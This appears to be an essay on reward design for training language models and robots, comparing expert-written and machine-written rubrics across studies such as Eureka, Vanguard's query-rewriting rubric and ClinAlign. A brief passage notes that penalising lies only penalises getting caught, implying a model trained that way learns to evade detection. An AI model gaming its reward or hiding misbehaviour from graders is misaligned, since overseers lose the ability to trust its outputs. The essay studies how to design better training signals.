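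Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones across 29 tasks and 10 kinds of robot. The reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and the training settings suited those rewards. They report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is 83%, so the headline figure seems to include ties. The result is still strong for a model that is now several generations old.

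It is less clear that the result supports training specialists against domain experts. GPT-4 outperformed training specialists at their own part of the work, which is turning a definition of success into a signal that a robot can learn from. The benchmark supplied the definition itself, the fitness function. Some searches started from the human rewards, and these did better than GPT-4 or the human rewards alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at building rewards from them, and that picking the variables is mostly common sense. That is reasonable for a robot hand, but it takes medical training to know that a haemophilia patient's falling blood pressure matters more than the swollen joint.

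Even in robotics, the fitness function did not capture everything people valued. When training a humanoid to run, the researchers replaced the automatic record with a person's written comments on how the robot moved. They then showed 20 people videos of this robot beside videos of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with the comments, which ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

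Later researchers have therefore tried to do without the fitness function. In *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization*, Tandon, Mishra and colleagues argue that writing a fitness function for a real system is as hard as designing the reward. In their method, the client gives requirements and ranks the measures that matter most. The method discards candidate rewards that meet the requirements less than 70% of the time and uses the ranking to choose among the rest. In tests on a simple balancing task and on tuning a database, its results were comparable to Eureka's on a common fitness measure and better at meeting the requirements. The client, who in this setting is the domain expert, defines good work in place of the benchmark.

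Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a group from Sony AI and several universities, went further in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They asked a language model to write rewards for a racing game from a one-sentence goal of winning races, obeying standard motorsport rules and showing good sportsmanship. The model was given the names and descriptions of the game's variables but not its code, so it relied on its own knowledge of physics and racing. In each of four rounds it wrote ten rewards. The team trained AI drivers on five of them, a second model compared the drivers in pairs using video and driving data, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the winner.

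The benchmark was GT Sophy, a superhuman AI driver whose reward took reinforcement learning experts and game designers a long time to refine. A new driver counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy runs. All ten attempts with human comments produced valid drivers, and three of those beat GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten attempts produced valid drivers, and one beat GT Sophy.

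The person who made this difference was a researcher, not a racing champion, which favours the specialists. But the paper says that most people can recognise a clean race, so although the game needed a human judge, an ordinary one was good enough. The second model was also a fairly good judge. It agreed with people who knew the game on 74% of comparisons, while those people agreed with each other on 79%. Later work may let models help non-experts grade in harder fields, a possibility that a later section examines.

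Most methods since then have improved the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree so the model can return to earlier ideas. *MLREF* (2026) breaks reward functions into modules and recombines them, with reported gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in handling objects over earlier methods. Human input has proved harder to remove. According to *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), earlier methods often need either human feedback or an extensive search. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that derives its own measures of success but starts from a person's description of the task.

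All these systems also depend on being able to try a reward and see what happens. A simulator can easily run ten thousand trials in which a robot drops a pen. Law and medicine have little that compares, so a language model that writes a rubric for contracts has no simulator to show that the rubric is bad. It has to get the rubric right from what it has read, and a later section examines whether it does so as well as a practitioner.

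### What a pass/fail grade does to training

The remaining argument is that reward design is a skill in its own right, which domain experts lack. A lawyer who wants honest answers might suggest a penalty for lying. A training specialist would see at once that the penalty applies only when the grader detects the lie. In practice, as *We need a field of Reward Function Design* observes, it is a penalty for getting caught.

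Pass/fail grading is a less obvious trap. Suppose a physician marks each answer 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not, as a licensing board would. In a group of G answers, a share q pass. The mean score is q, and the variance is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which simplifies to q(1 − q). As *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, GRPO's formula then gives

advantage of a pass = √((1 − q)/q)

advantage of a fail = −√(q/(1 − q))

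If two of eight answers pass, the pass rate q is 0.25, and the advantage is +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each fail. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses this problem.

It happens often. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all G attempts score alike is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

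If a model answers a question acceptably one time in ten, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same pass-or-fail grade is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The model therefore learns nothing from about 43% of the groups, although the developer has paid to generate and grade every answer in them.

| Chance that one attempt passes | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 64 that teach nothing |
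|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% |

A strict physician would probably write hard questions and fail most answers, which would put her in the top rows of the table. Her grades could all be correct, so she would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Training specialists have several remedies that require no medical knowledge. They can sample larger groups, choose easier questions, or replace the group's mean with a fixed reference, as *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes, so that every pass counts +1 and every fail −1 whatever the rest of the group did. Partial credit, which a finance project in the next section uses, also makes ties much rarer, but it raises a medical question because somebody has to decide which of two unacceptable answers is less bad, for example one that names the wrong drug or one that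 names the right drug at a dangerous dose.

### How well specialists design rewards

If reward design is training specialists' skill, they should be good at it. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students at four American research universities, each spend an hour on a small problem called Hungry Thirsty.

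An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 0.1 probability of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is for it to go without hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward with four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

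Most participants (53%) submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would not do the task as well as it could. The main cause was that they misunderstood how the algorithm uses the reward. Some 83% rated how good each situation was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that the agent maximises the total over time.

One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1.0), worst to be both (−1.0), and better to be hungry without thirst (0.3) than thirsty without hunger (−0.35). This ranking sounds sensible, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller grid, the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat. An agent that stays there and keeps drinking collects up to 0.3 per step. An agent that goes to the food, even if it is lucky enough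 not to become thirsty on the way, collects 0.3 for each of nine steps, then 1.0 for each of about ten steps while it eats, and then −1.0 for each of nine steps as it walks back thirsty. That comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues confirmed the pattern by computer. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by their results with one learning algorithm, then ranked them again after changing only the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order.

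These findings partly support the specialists, because a reward that works under one set of training conditions can fail under another. Somebody who knows the conditions therefore has to be involved, since a physician who sends in a finished list of weights cannot know how those weights will work in training.

But the people who made these mistakes were the specialists. They also had an exact definition of success, which designers of medical or legal rewards do not have. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added something of their own. The study covers a single toy problem, and some participants qualified through a university course rather than research. GRPO also gives one score to a whole answer, so the error of rating each step does not carry over directly. A rubric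 writer can still make a similar error by weighing each criterion separately and forgetting that the model will maximise the sum.

How training specialists are taught may explain some of this. According to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

### How well people without AI training do

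Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, recruited participants online, most of whom had never taken a course on AI. They showed 15 of them short videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. The participants had to write instructions that would produce the behaviour they had seen, both as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and as a reward (a table of points for actions in given situations). The researchers expected goals to be easier.

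| Version of the study | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that show which facts stop being true, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Points for situations only, not actions, 15 people | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, participants often listed facts that were true only halfway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it has put down by the end. Once the videos made such changes visible, goals and rewards performed about equally well. Participants still found rewards more tiring, spent nearly twice as long on them, and overwhelmingly preferred goals. Another 15 people predicted behaviour from a given goal or reward, and were right more than 90% of the time with both.

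In the main study, 47% of the rewards were correct. The same share of Booth and colleagues' experts wrote rewards that worked in every layout, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The main study's tasks had six or seven facts, no element of chance, and a single behaviour to reproduce, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people without technical training cannot write rewards. A short video was enough to teach the participants the basic notation, and a clearer view of the robot's situation removed many of their mistakes with goals.

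Specialists can also check a reward against somebody else's judgement before they spend money on training. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners had to choose between reward functions on behalf of another person, such as a domain expert. Under some conditions they had the help of a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. The simplest version, which the Gran Turismo researchers also used, takes n pairs of attempts for which someone has said which is better, and counts the number P on which the reward function prefers the same one:

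coefficient = (2P − n) / n

A reward that agrees on 8 of 10 pairs scores 0.6. One that agrees on half scores 0, no better than chance, and one that always disagrees scores −1. The calculation needs no training run, but it needs enough comparisons. In the racing game, Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to clearly beat guessing at which trained driver would win, and a single run of their method collected at most 40. A model could supply the comparisons for that game because its choices came close to those of people who knew it. For contracts or treatment plans, a specialist using the coefficient has to get the comparisons from practitioners, or first show that a model's choices match theirs.

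## The case for a small amount of expert judgement, scaled by specialists

Checking a reward against a practitioner's choices takes far less of the practitioner's time than writing a rubric for every task. A third view of reward design relies on this difference. Practitioners judge a sample of the model's attempts and explain their judgements, and training specialists turn the explanations into a signal that a computer can calculate millions of times. Bridgewater's team also limited its use of experts, but it still trained on one verdict per document, whereas here the specialists try to apply the experts' reasons to cases that no expert has seen.

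### Vanguard's pipeline

In October 2026, Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the American investment company Vanguard published a detailed example, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. People seldom use the same words as the documents they need, so a rewritten query may find passages that the original question would miss. A search engine fetches the passages, and another language model answers from them. They trained only the rewriter, so any change in the results comes from its queries.

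The method starts with about 100 pairs, each made up of a question and one rewrite of it. The researchers chose the pairs so that some rewrites changed the question and others merely copied it, and so that some searches found the answer and others missed it. An expert marks each rewrite 0, 1 or 2, according to whether the passages it retrieved answer the question, and explains the mark under four headings. These headings then become the criteria of a rubric, with weights that also come from the experts:

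| Criterion | What a good query does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intent fidelity | Keeps what the user wants to know | 0.35 |
| Entity grounding | Gives the important names, dates and places correctly | 0.25 |
| Specificity | Adds terms that single out the right documents, without padding | 0.25 |
| Well-formedness | Is one clean line with no chatter | 0.15 |

A model judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The rubric score is the weighted sum of these marks, divided by 2 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Before any training, the researchers compare the judge's scores with the experts' marks and check that the rubric ranks strong rewrites above weak ones, such as verbatim copies. They then train the rewriter with GRPO on a blend of two scores:

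R = a · R_retrieval + (1 − a) · R_rubric

The weight a was 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55 in different runs. A program calculates R_retrieval from the search results. Each retrieved passage that contains the known answer adds 1/log₂(rank + 1), so higher-ranked passages count for more. The program divides the total by 2.13, the total for three such passages in the top three places, and caps the result at 1. It then multiplies the result by two factors. One falls to as little as 0.4 if the query has lost the question's important words and names, and the other to 0.5 if the text is untidy.

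If a query returns the answer in seventh place, a pass/fail reward based only on the top three results gives it 0, the same as a query that finds nothing. If the program instead checks ten results and makes no deductions, the retrieval score is (1/log₂ 8)/2.13 = 0.156. If the judge gives full marks except for a 1 on specificity, the rubric score is 0.875, and with a = 0.85 the blended reward is 0.26. A query that finds nothing, is vague about the user's intent and drops the key name might get 0.45 from the rubric and 0.07 overall. Because these rewards differ, GRPO can push the model towards the first query.

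### Where the gains came from

The rewriter was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which was trained on 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each. Before training, Bansal and colleagues measured how often each reward varied within a group of eight, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which all scores tie. They then tested the trained versions on 9,000 other questions. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which at least one of the first three passages contains the answer.

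| Method | Groups in which the reward varied | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Question as typed, no rewriting | – | 71.91% |
| Rewriting by a prompted model, no training | – | 67.90% |
| Pass/fail reward | 6.5% | 67.96% |
| Reward that rises in steps (from the earlier DeepRetrieval) | 17.5% | 68.54% |
| Graded retrieval score alone | 41.4% | 71.94% |
| Retrieval score and rubric, a = 0.85 | 44.6% | 74.00% |

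The researchers claim gains of up to 6% in Recall@3, which is the difference of six percentage points between the pass/fail reward and the full blend. But the rewriter trained with the pass/fail reward did worse than no rewriting, and the full blend's gain over the question as typed is 2.09 points. With 9,000 questions, the sampling error of each figure is about half a point, so the improvement is probably real. The researchers report only one training run for each setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

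The comparison with pass/fail grading also makes the blend look slightly better than it is. The researchers switched on a feature that replaces tied groups with new ones for the graded rewards, but switched it off for the pass/fail reward so that it would not hide the stall they wanted to show. They also report that all eight rewrites failed in 18.34% of groups. If that figure is comparable with the 6.5%, all eight succeeded in about three quarters of groups, and most of the wasted computing went on questions that were already easy. A training specialist could have removed many of those questions without asking anyone in finance.

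Grading the retrieval score made the reward vary in 41.4% of groups, yet the model only matched the results of using the original question unchanged. The rubric hardly changed the share of groups with varying rewards, but it added two points of recall. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that how finely the reward is graded largely determines whether GRPO can learn, because what the reward measured also mattered.

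The best evidence for the rubric comes from a test in which the retrieval cut-off changed after training. A model trained on the retrieval score over the top ten results lost 2.96 points when the researchers tested it on the top three, and fell to 68.98%, below the untrained baseline. When the training signal also included the rubric, the loss was between 0.06 and 0.42 points. Training on the retrieval score had fitted the model to one cut-off, whereas the rubric's criteria for a good query apply at any cut-off. The rubric also slightly improved the final answers. Two model judges not used in training gave them an average of 0.755 out of 1 with the rubric and 0.743 without it.

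### How much of this is financial expertise

The experiments provide little evidence about finance because their questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions that people typed into Google. Any careful reader can judge whether a rewrite keeps the point of such a question, and the four criteria aren't specific to any field. The retrieval score already includes cruder checks for three of them, based on matching words and counting stray characters. Bansal and colleagues call this rubric a domain-general version for a pilot and say that an expert field would need its own.

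The study did not include a model trained on a rubric that an engineer or a language model had written without seeing the experts' marks, so it can't show what the marks contributed. It shows only that a graded reward with sensible criteria beats a pass/fail one, and a supporter of training specialists could accept that without changing her mind.

The method also relied on human input beyond the experts' marks. The researchers say it needs no answer key for each question, but R_retrieval counts passages that contain the known answer, which Natural Questions supplies for every training question. A company's internal documents come with no such key, and writing one could take far more of the experts' time than marking 100 rewrites.

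The check on the judge is also weak. The researchers describe the marks as held out, but the marks come from the same 100 pairs that produced the criteria, and the judge's prompt takes its examples from that set. The researchers report no figure for how closely the judge agreed with the experts.

That figure matters because the judge does nearly all the grading. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different judges, and the results varied widely with the judge. The three-point scale may also add noise. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) let judges mark a criterion "partially satisfied", but converted the marks to pass or fail because judges agreed less with one another and with human experts on that middle category. Vanguard could do the same for each criterion without returning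 to pass/fail rewards, because four criteria with its weights still allow 11 different totals.

### Game designers who teach by choosing

Microsoft researchers tried a similar division of labour on video games several years earlier. Designers decide how a character should move and engineers write the code, but a quality such as stealth is much easier to recognise than to put into a formula. In *Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021), the designer and an engineer first agree on a task, and the engineer trains an agent to perform it. The designer then watches short clips of the agent and picks those closest to the style she wants. A reward model trained on her choices adds a style reward to the task reward.

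The idea of learning from such choices came from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), whose experiments needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of comparisons from non-experts for most tasks. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the games version, in which an agent had to go around two walls to reach a goal. Left to itself, the agent scraped along the walls, which is the shortest way but looks wrong in a game. Fifty comparisons were enough to teach it a more central path.

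When the style reward weighed too much, the agent moved to the point furthest from the walls and ignored the goal. The researchers corrected this with potential-based reward shaping, which subtracts the previous step's style reward at each step, so that the agent earns nothing by staying in a spot with a high style reward. They also replaced the ratio between the two rewards, which designers can't interpret, with a limit they can understand, such as reaching the goal within 15 seconds. A program raises the weight of the style reward until the agent exceeds that limit, then lowers it.

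The researchers played the role of designer themselves and had not yet run a study with real designers. They also expected harder tasks to need more comparisons. Aytemiz and colleagues point out that each choice carries one bit of information. A Vanguard expert gives a rewrite five marks, each on a three-point scale, which together can carry nearly eight bits. Asking experts for reasons as well as choices therefore uses their time efficiently, as long as they can state the reasons.

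Recent work at Sony gives training specialists a larger role. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026), engineers write a separate reward for each style of play, including 18 for the adventure game *Horizon Forbidden West*. The agent trains on many weightings of these rewards, so a user can later set the strength of each style without retraining it. In the racing game *Gran Turismo*, one setting makes the driver spare its tyres, and a negative value of that setting makes it drift through corners. The user has immediate control, but only over styles for which an engineer has already written a reward.

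### One person who answers for quality

Companies that build AI products for a single profession have to decide how far to divide the work between domain experts and training specialists. Lovejoy, a doctor who became an AI engineer, has worked at several of them. *How to Leverage Domain Expertise* (Lovejoy, 2026) distinguishes three positions that a domain expert can hold.

| Position | Who judges the output | Who improves the product |
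|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The expert | The expert, often by rewriting prompts |
| Evaluator | The expert defines the measures and sets up the reviews | Mostly engineers |
| Architect | A system that the expert designs | The same system, largely without people |

All three positions belong to domain experts, not engineers. The Evaluator comes closest to Vanguard's arrangement. Lovejoy would choose it only where somebody can measure quality meaningfully, and he keeps the expert in the loop where quality is a matter of taste. At Granola, which makes meeting notes, a former journalist wrote all the prompts and still decides what a good note looks like. At Tandem, which writes up doctors' consultations, one doctor could not cover every specialty and country, so the company gave many doctors their own part of the product, with thousands of prompt variations. If doctors in different places want different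 notes, a single rubric based on one sample would suit few of them.

*Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025) describes how clinicians helped improve the software at Anterior, where Lovejoy worked. The software decides whether an American health insurer should approve a treatment at once or pass it to a clinician. Before a knee operation, for example, it must decide whether the records document at least six weeks of unsuccessful conservative therapy. A clinician has to judge whether partial relief counts as unsuccessful, and whether a note that physiotherapy began eight weeks ago proves that it continued. Anterior's clinicians mark the software's decisions right or wrong and choose the type of each failure from a list. Engineers then receive, for example, 100 recent cases of one type and work on them until the score improves. Lovejoy reports that accuracy rose from about 95% to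 about 99%.

The company reported these figures itself, and the work mostly concerned prompts and background knowledge, not training. But the same cases could be used in a reward signal, and unlike Vanguard's process, this one usefully keeps clinicians reviewing for as long as the product runs. Lovejoy also wants a single "principal domain expert" to have the final say on quality. He recalls a company where two senior clinicians could only advise, progress was slow, and both left within about 18 months. His own career combines the skills he recommends, so he may underrate teams that divide them.

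### Whether a small sample covers the rare cases

This approach is better than the other two only if a small sample of expert judgements covers the rare cases that matter most. Otherwise a company would do better to have practitioners write criteria for each kind of case, or to save money by letting specialists write generic ones.

A small random sample can easily miss rare types of case. If a type makes up a share f of all cases, a random sample of 100 misses it entirely with probability (1 − f)¹⁰⁰.

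| How common the case is | Chance that 100 random cases include none | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |

The effect of the omission grows because the judge applies the rubric to every rewrite. In a training set of Vanguard's size, a type of question that makes up one in a thousand would appear 79 times, and the judge would score 632 rewrites of it using criteria written by people who had not seen one. Suppose a customer asks about a retirement account inherited from a spouse. American tax rules give a surviving spouse options that other heirs lack, so a query that drops the word "spouse" may bring up the wrong advice. A judge that does not know the rule could easily give that query full marks for intent, because it keeps most of the question.

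Statistical methods can be used to work out how many expert ratings are enough to estimate an average, but that is a different purpose from designing a reward signal. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how far a model's ratings can replace an expert's in such an estimate. If the estimate would take n* expert ratings alone, and the squared correlation between expert and model ratings is ρ², the number of expert ratings needed can fall towards n*(1 − ρ²) as the model rates more cases. With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, for example, 65 expert ratings are enough alongside 2,000 from the model, and further model ratings cannot reduce the number below 60.

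Kim also advises developers to send experts more of the cases where the model predicts their judgements badly. She cites work on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. But a one-in-a-thousand case hardly affects an average, so a sample can estimate the average well without including any such case.

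A better sample would deliberately include dangerous questions. The researchers balanced Vanguard's sample by features that a program can detect, such as whether a rewrite copied the question. A program cannot pick out dangerous questions unless someone specifies what makes them dangerous, but an experienced adviser could probably name a dozen in an hour. Specialists can also refine the criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, count poor coverage among the common faults of generated rubrics, and repeatedly break coarse criteria into finer ones. Their method could split "keeps the user's intent" into several checks, but it would include a check on the heir's relationship to the deceased only if the model doing the splitting had learned that this relationship matters.

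Anterior's continuing review will eventually cover the rare cases, but only after the software has handled some of them. That is tolerable for a delayed knee operation but much less so for a haemorrhage. In a direct test, practitioners who had no part in the rubric would collect rare and serious cases and compare the judge's scores on them with their own. Bansal and colleagues did not run such a test, but they warn that any blind spot in a few experts' judgement spreads to everything the rubric grades, and they suggest that experts mark new samples from time to time. Each new round would add to an expert budget that they describe as small and fixed.

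## Do expert-written criteria train better models than machine-written ones?

If a language model can write criteria that train a medical model as well as physicians' criteria do, a company with a small expert budget should use its physicians' time for something else. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because HealthBench supplies thousands of physician-written criteria that researchers can train on or test against. So far, criteria from a language model have produced most of the improvement, and physicians' contributions have been smaller and less consistent. However, the best machine-written criteria also drew on physicians' judgment, because the language model had seen either physicians' choices between answers or answers that clinicians had approved.

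### How ClinAlign made its criteria

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, trained the same small model several times on criteria with different amounts of physician input. They started with 103,575 questions people had asked chatbots, each with two answers. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, picked out 7,034 medical questions. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each, and the study used the majority choice, although their agreement was only moderate.

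GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria that a reader could check. One physician reviewed the draft, flagged wrong criteria, clarified ambiguous ones and pointed out missing ones. A second physician audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went back for another round. About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three.

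ClinAlign's 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours in total at $24 an hour, which cost $15,172.80, or $2.16 and 5.4 minutes per question. If the total includes the choices between answers as well as the revisions, those 5.4 minutes cover at least five physician judgements, or about a minute each. ClinAlign therefore tests the value of quick edits. Criteria written with more care might help more, and ClinConsensus's physicians spent a day or two on each case.

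The researchers also wanted criteria they could reuse on new questions, so they sorted the finished rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, the user's medical knowledge and 21 types of task. Within each group, software clustered similar criteria, GPT-5.1 summarised each cluster in a sentence, and physicians edited the summaries into 119 principles. One principle, for possible emergencies, is to use calm language and give ordered next steps, including when and where to seek urgent care. The physicians also added a task type, guidance on procedures and surgery, which patients often ask about but GPT-5.1's groupings had under-represented. For a new question, GPT-5.1 looks up the relevant principles, 22.9 on average, and turns them into specific criteria.

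### What the physicians' revisions added

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge its answers against the criteria. The table gives scores on HealthBench, its hard subset, and two parts of LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark that draws on patient records and expert-written scenarios.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench overall | LLMEval-Med safety and ethics | LLMEval-Med reasoning |
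|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| Criteria from the 119 principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

Training with rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 raised scores on HealthBench-Hard by 16.0 points, about 90% of the 17.7-point gain from the rubrics physicians had revised. On the whole of HealthBench, the drafts gained 6.3 points and the revised rubrics 10.4, so the drafts achieved about 61% of the gain. On the reasoning questions, the drafts produced no gain and the revised rubrics gained 6.9 points, although Lyu and colleagues describe their gains in reasoning as inconsistent.

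The drafts may have helped so much on the hard subset because a model that starts at 5.2 points probably leaves out things that any sensible checklist would mention. The revisions' 1.7-point gain there could be chance, since the researchers give no margins of error. The 4.1-point gain on the full benchmark is less likely to be chance.

Lyu and colleagues write that physician supervision made triage and escalation more consistent, but the revised rubrics did worse than the drafts on their only separate safety score, 81.7 against 85.3. They instructed GPT-5.1 to focus on safety, so its drafts may have rewarded warnings that physicians later removed as excessive. If so, the physicians could have been right to remove them and still lowered the score. Finding out would require reading the answers.

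The principles matched the revised rubrics on HealthBench and beat them on its hard subset, but scored lower on both LLMEval-Med measures. Their main advantage is that they can be extended to new questions without physicians reviewing them. Adding 16,872 questions this way raised the hard-subset score by 2.8 points, more than the physicians' edits had. In a separate test with fixed compute, scores rose steadily as the number of different questions increased from 1,000 to 20,000. This favours applying a small amount of expert judgement to many questions.

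### Physicians had already shaped the drafts

In ClinAlign, GPT-5.1 wrote every draft knowing which of two answers the physicians preferred, so it only had to work out what made that answer better. A model without that information would have to know what good care looks like. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that a company can skip the physicians and lose little.

The hint gave GPT-5.1 useful information. Individual physicians agreed with the chatbot users who had originally compared the answers only 60–64% of the time. With the users' choices as the hint, GPT-5.1 would have started from a different winner in more than a third of cases and might have written criteria that favoured the worse answer. The experiment did not test GPT-5.1 with the question alone, so its 90% reflects the physicians' verdicts as well as the model's work. The remaining 10% is what the physicians added by correcting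 the written criteria.

HealthBench is a set of physician-written rubrics that a language model applies, so answers earn credit only for qualities that physicians put into words. If the revised rubrics taught the model something that a physician would notice but no criterion mentions, the score would not reflect it. The test may also score every method in the table too highly, because a model that learns from checklists learns to cover many points, which raises its score on a checklist whether or not a patient would find the answer better.

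### Criteria written with and without a reference answer

An experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards* comes closer to leaving experts out. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini scored each training answer from 1 to 10, and only the material given to guide its scoring varied.

| What the judge used to mark training answers | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
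|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| HealthBench's physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Machine-written criteria without any clinical input raised the score by 8.1 points over marking with no criteria, and the physicians' criteria added another 2.8. That 2.8-point gap is the closest thing to a measure of what is lost by leaving experts out of the writing, and it is smaller than the gain from having criteria at all. Surprisingly, the physicians' criteria came second, even though the test used criteria written by the same group of physicians, which should have favoured them.

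The best criteria came from a language model that had seen a reference answer. HealthBench includes a clinician-vetted ideal answer for 4,203 of its 5,000 conversations, and these were presumably the references. The same clinical knowledge helped much less when the researchers trained the model to imitate expert answers directly, without any reward. That version scored 20.4%, below even the bare marks.

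An example from the study's medical training set shows what a reference answer can contribute. A patient weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The standard formula multiplies the base deficit by the weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. GPT-4o, which wrote the criteria, gave equal weight to applying the formula and recommending the lower dose. A model that had seen only the question might have written criteria that rewarded the full 780 mEq.

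The researchers rightly describe machine-written criteria with references and physician-written criteria as comparable. The two differ by only 1.1 points, and results may vary by more than that between runs, since the study reports both 35.9% and 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up. The researchers also write that even their weakest rubrics significantly surpassed marking against a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points (32.0% against 31.7%).

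The study also claims that expert guidance is crucial when a model writes criteria, based partly on a separate test of judges. The researchers took clinician-approved answers and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each. Judges picked the original more often when they had criteria, and most often when the criteria came from reference answers. But if the reference was the same clinician-approved answer, as seems likely, the criteria described one of the two answers being compared. That would make the original easier to recognise even if the criteria were clinically poor.

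### Which criteria matter, and which model writes them

The same researchers removed parts of the machine-written rubrics to see what each contributed. Training with the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, and training with only the criteria labelled Essential gave 34.9%, so the less important criteria helped. This may be partly because a longer list gives the judge more ways to tell two answers apart, which GRPO requires.

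Removing the labels that mark each criterion's importance raised the score to 38.8%. The labels came from o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, so the result suggests that machine-assigned importance labels add little. It doesn't show what a physician's labels would add, so it is limited evidence against the view that practitioners contribute mainly by knowing what matters most, as in the haemophilia case.

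Removing the Pitfall criteria, which name mistakes to avoid, made no difference. The researchers suggest that good ones are hard for a model to write because they require anticipating the most common or most dangerous errors, which often takes clinical expertise. Physicians presumably do this better, and HealthBench's criteria include many negative ones, yet the model trained on those criteria had no clear advantage in average score. The average could miss a real benefit from physicians' warnings, because rare errors hardly affect it.

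The study also varied the language model that wrote the criteria, this time without reference answers.

| Writer of the criteria | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |
| o3-mini with reference answers | 35.9% |

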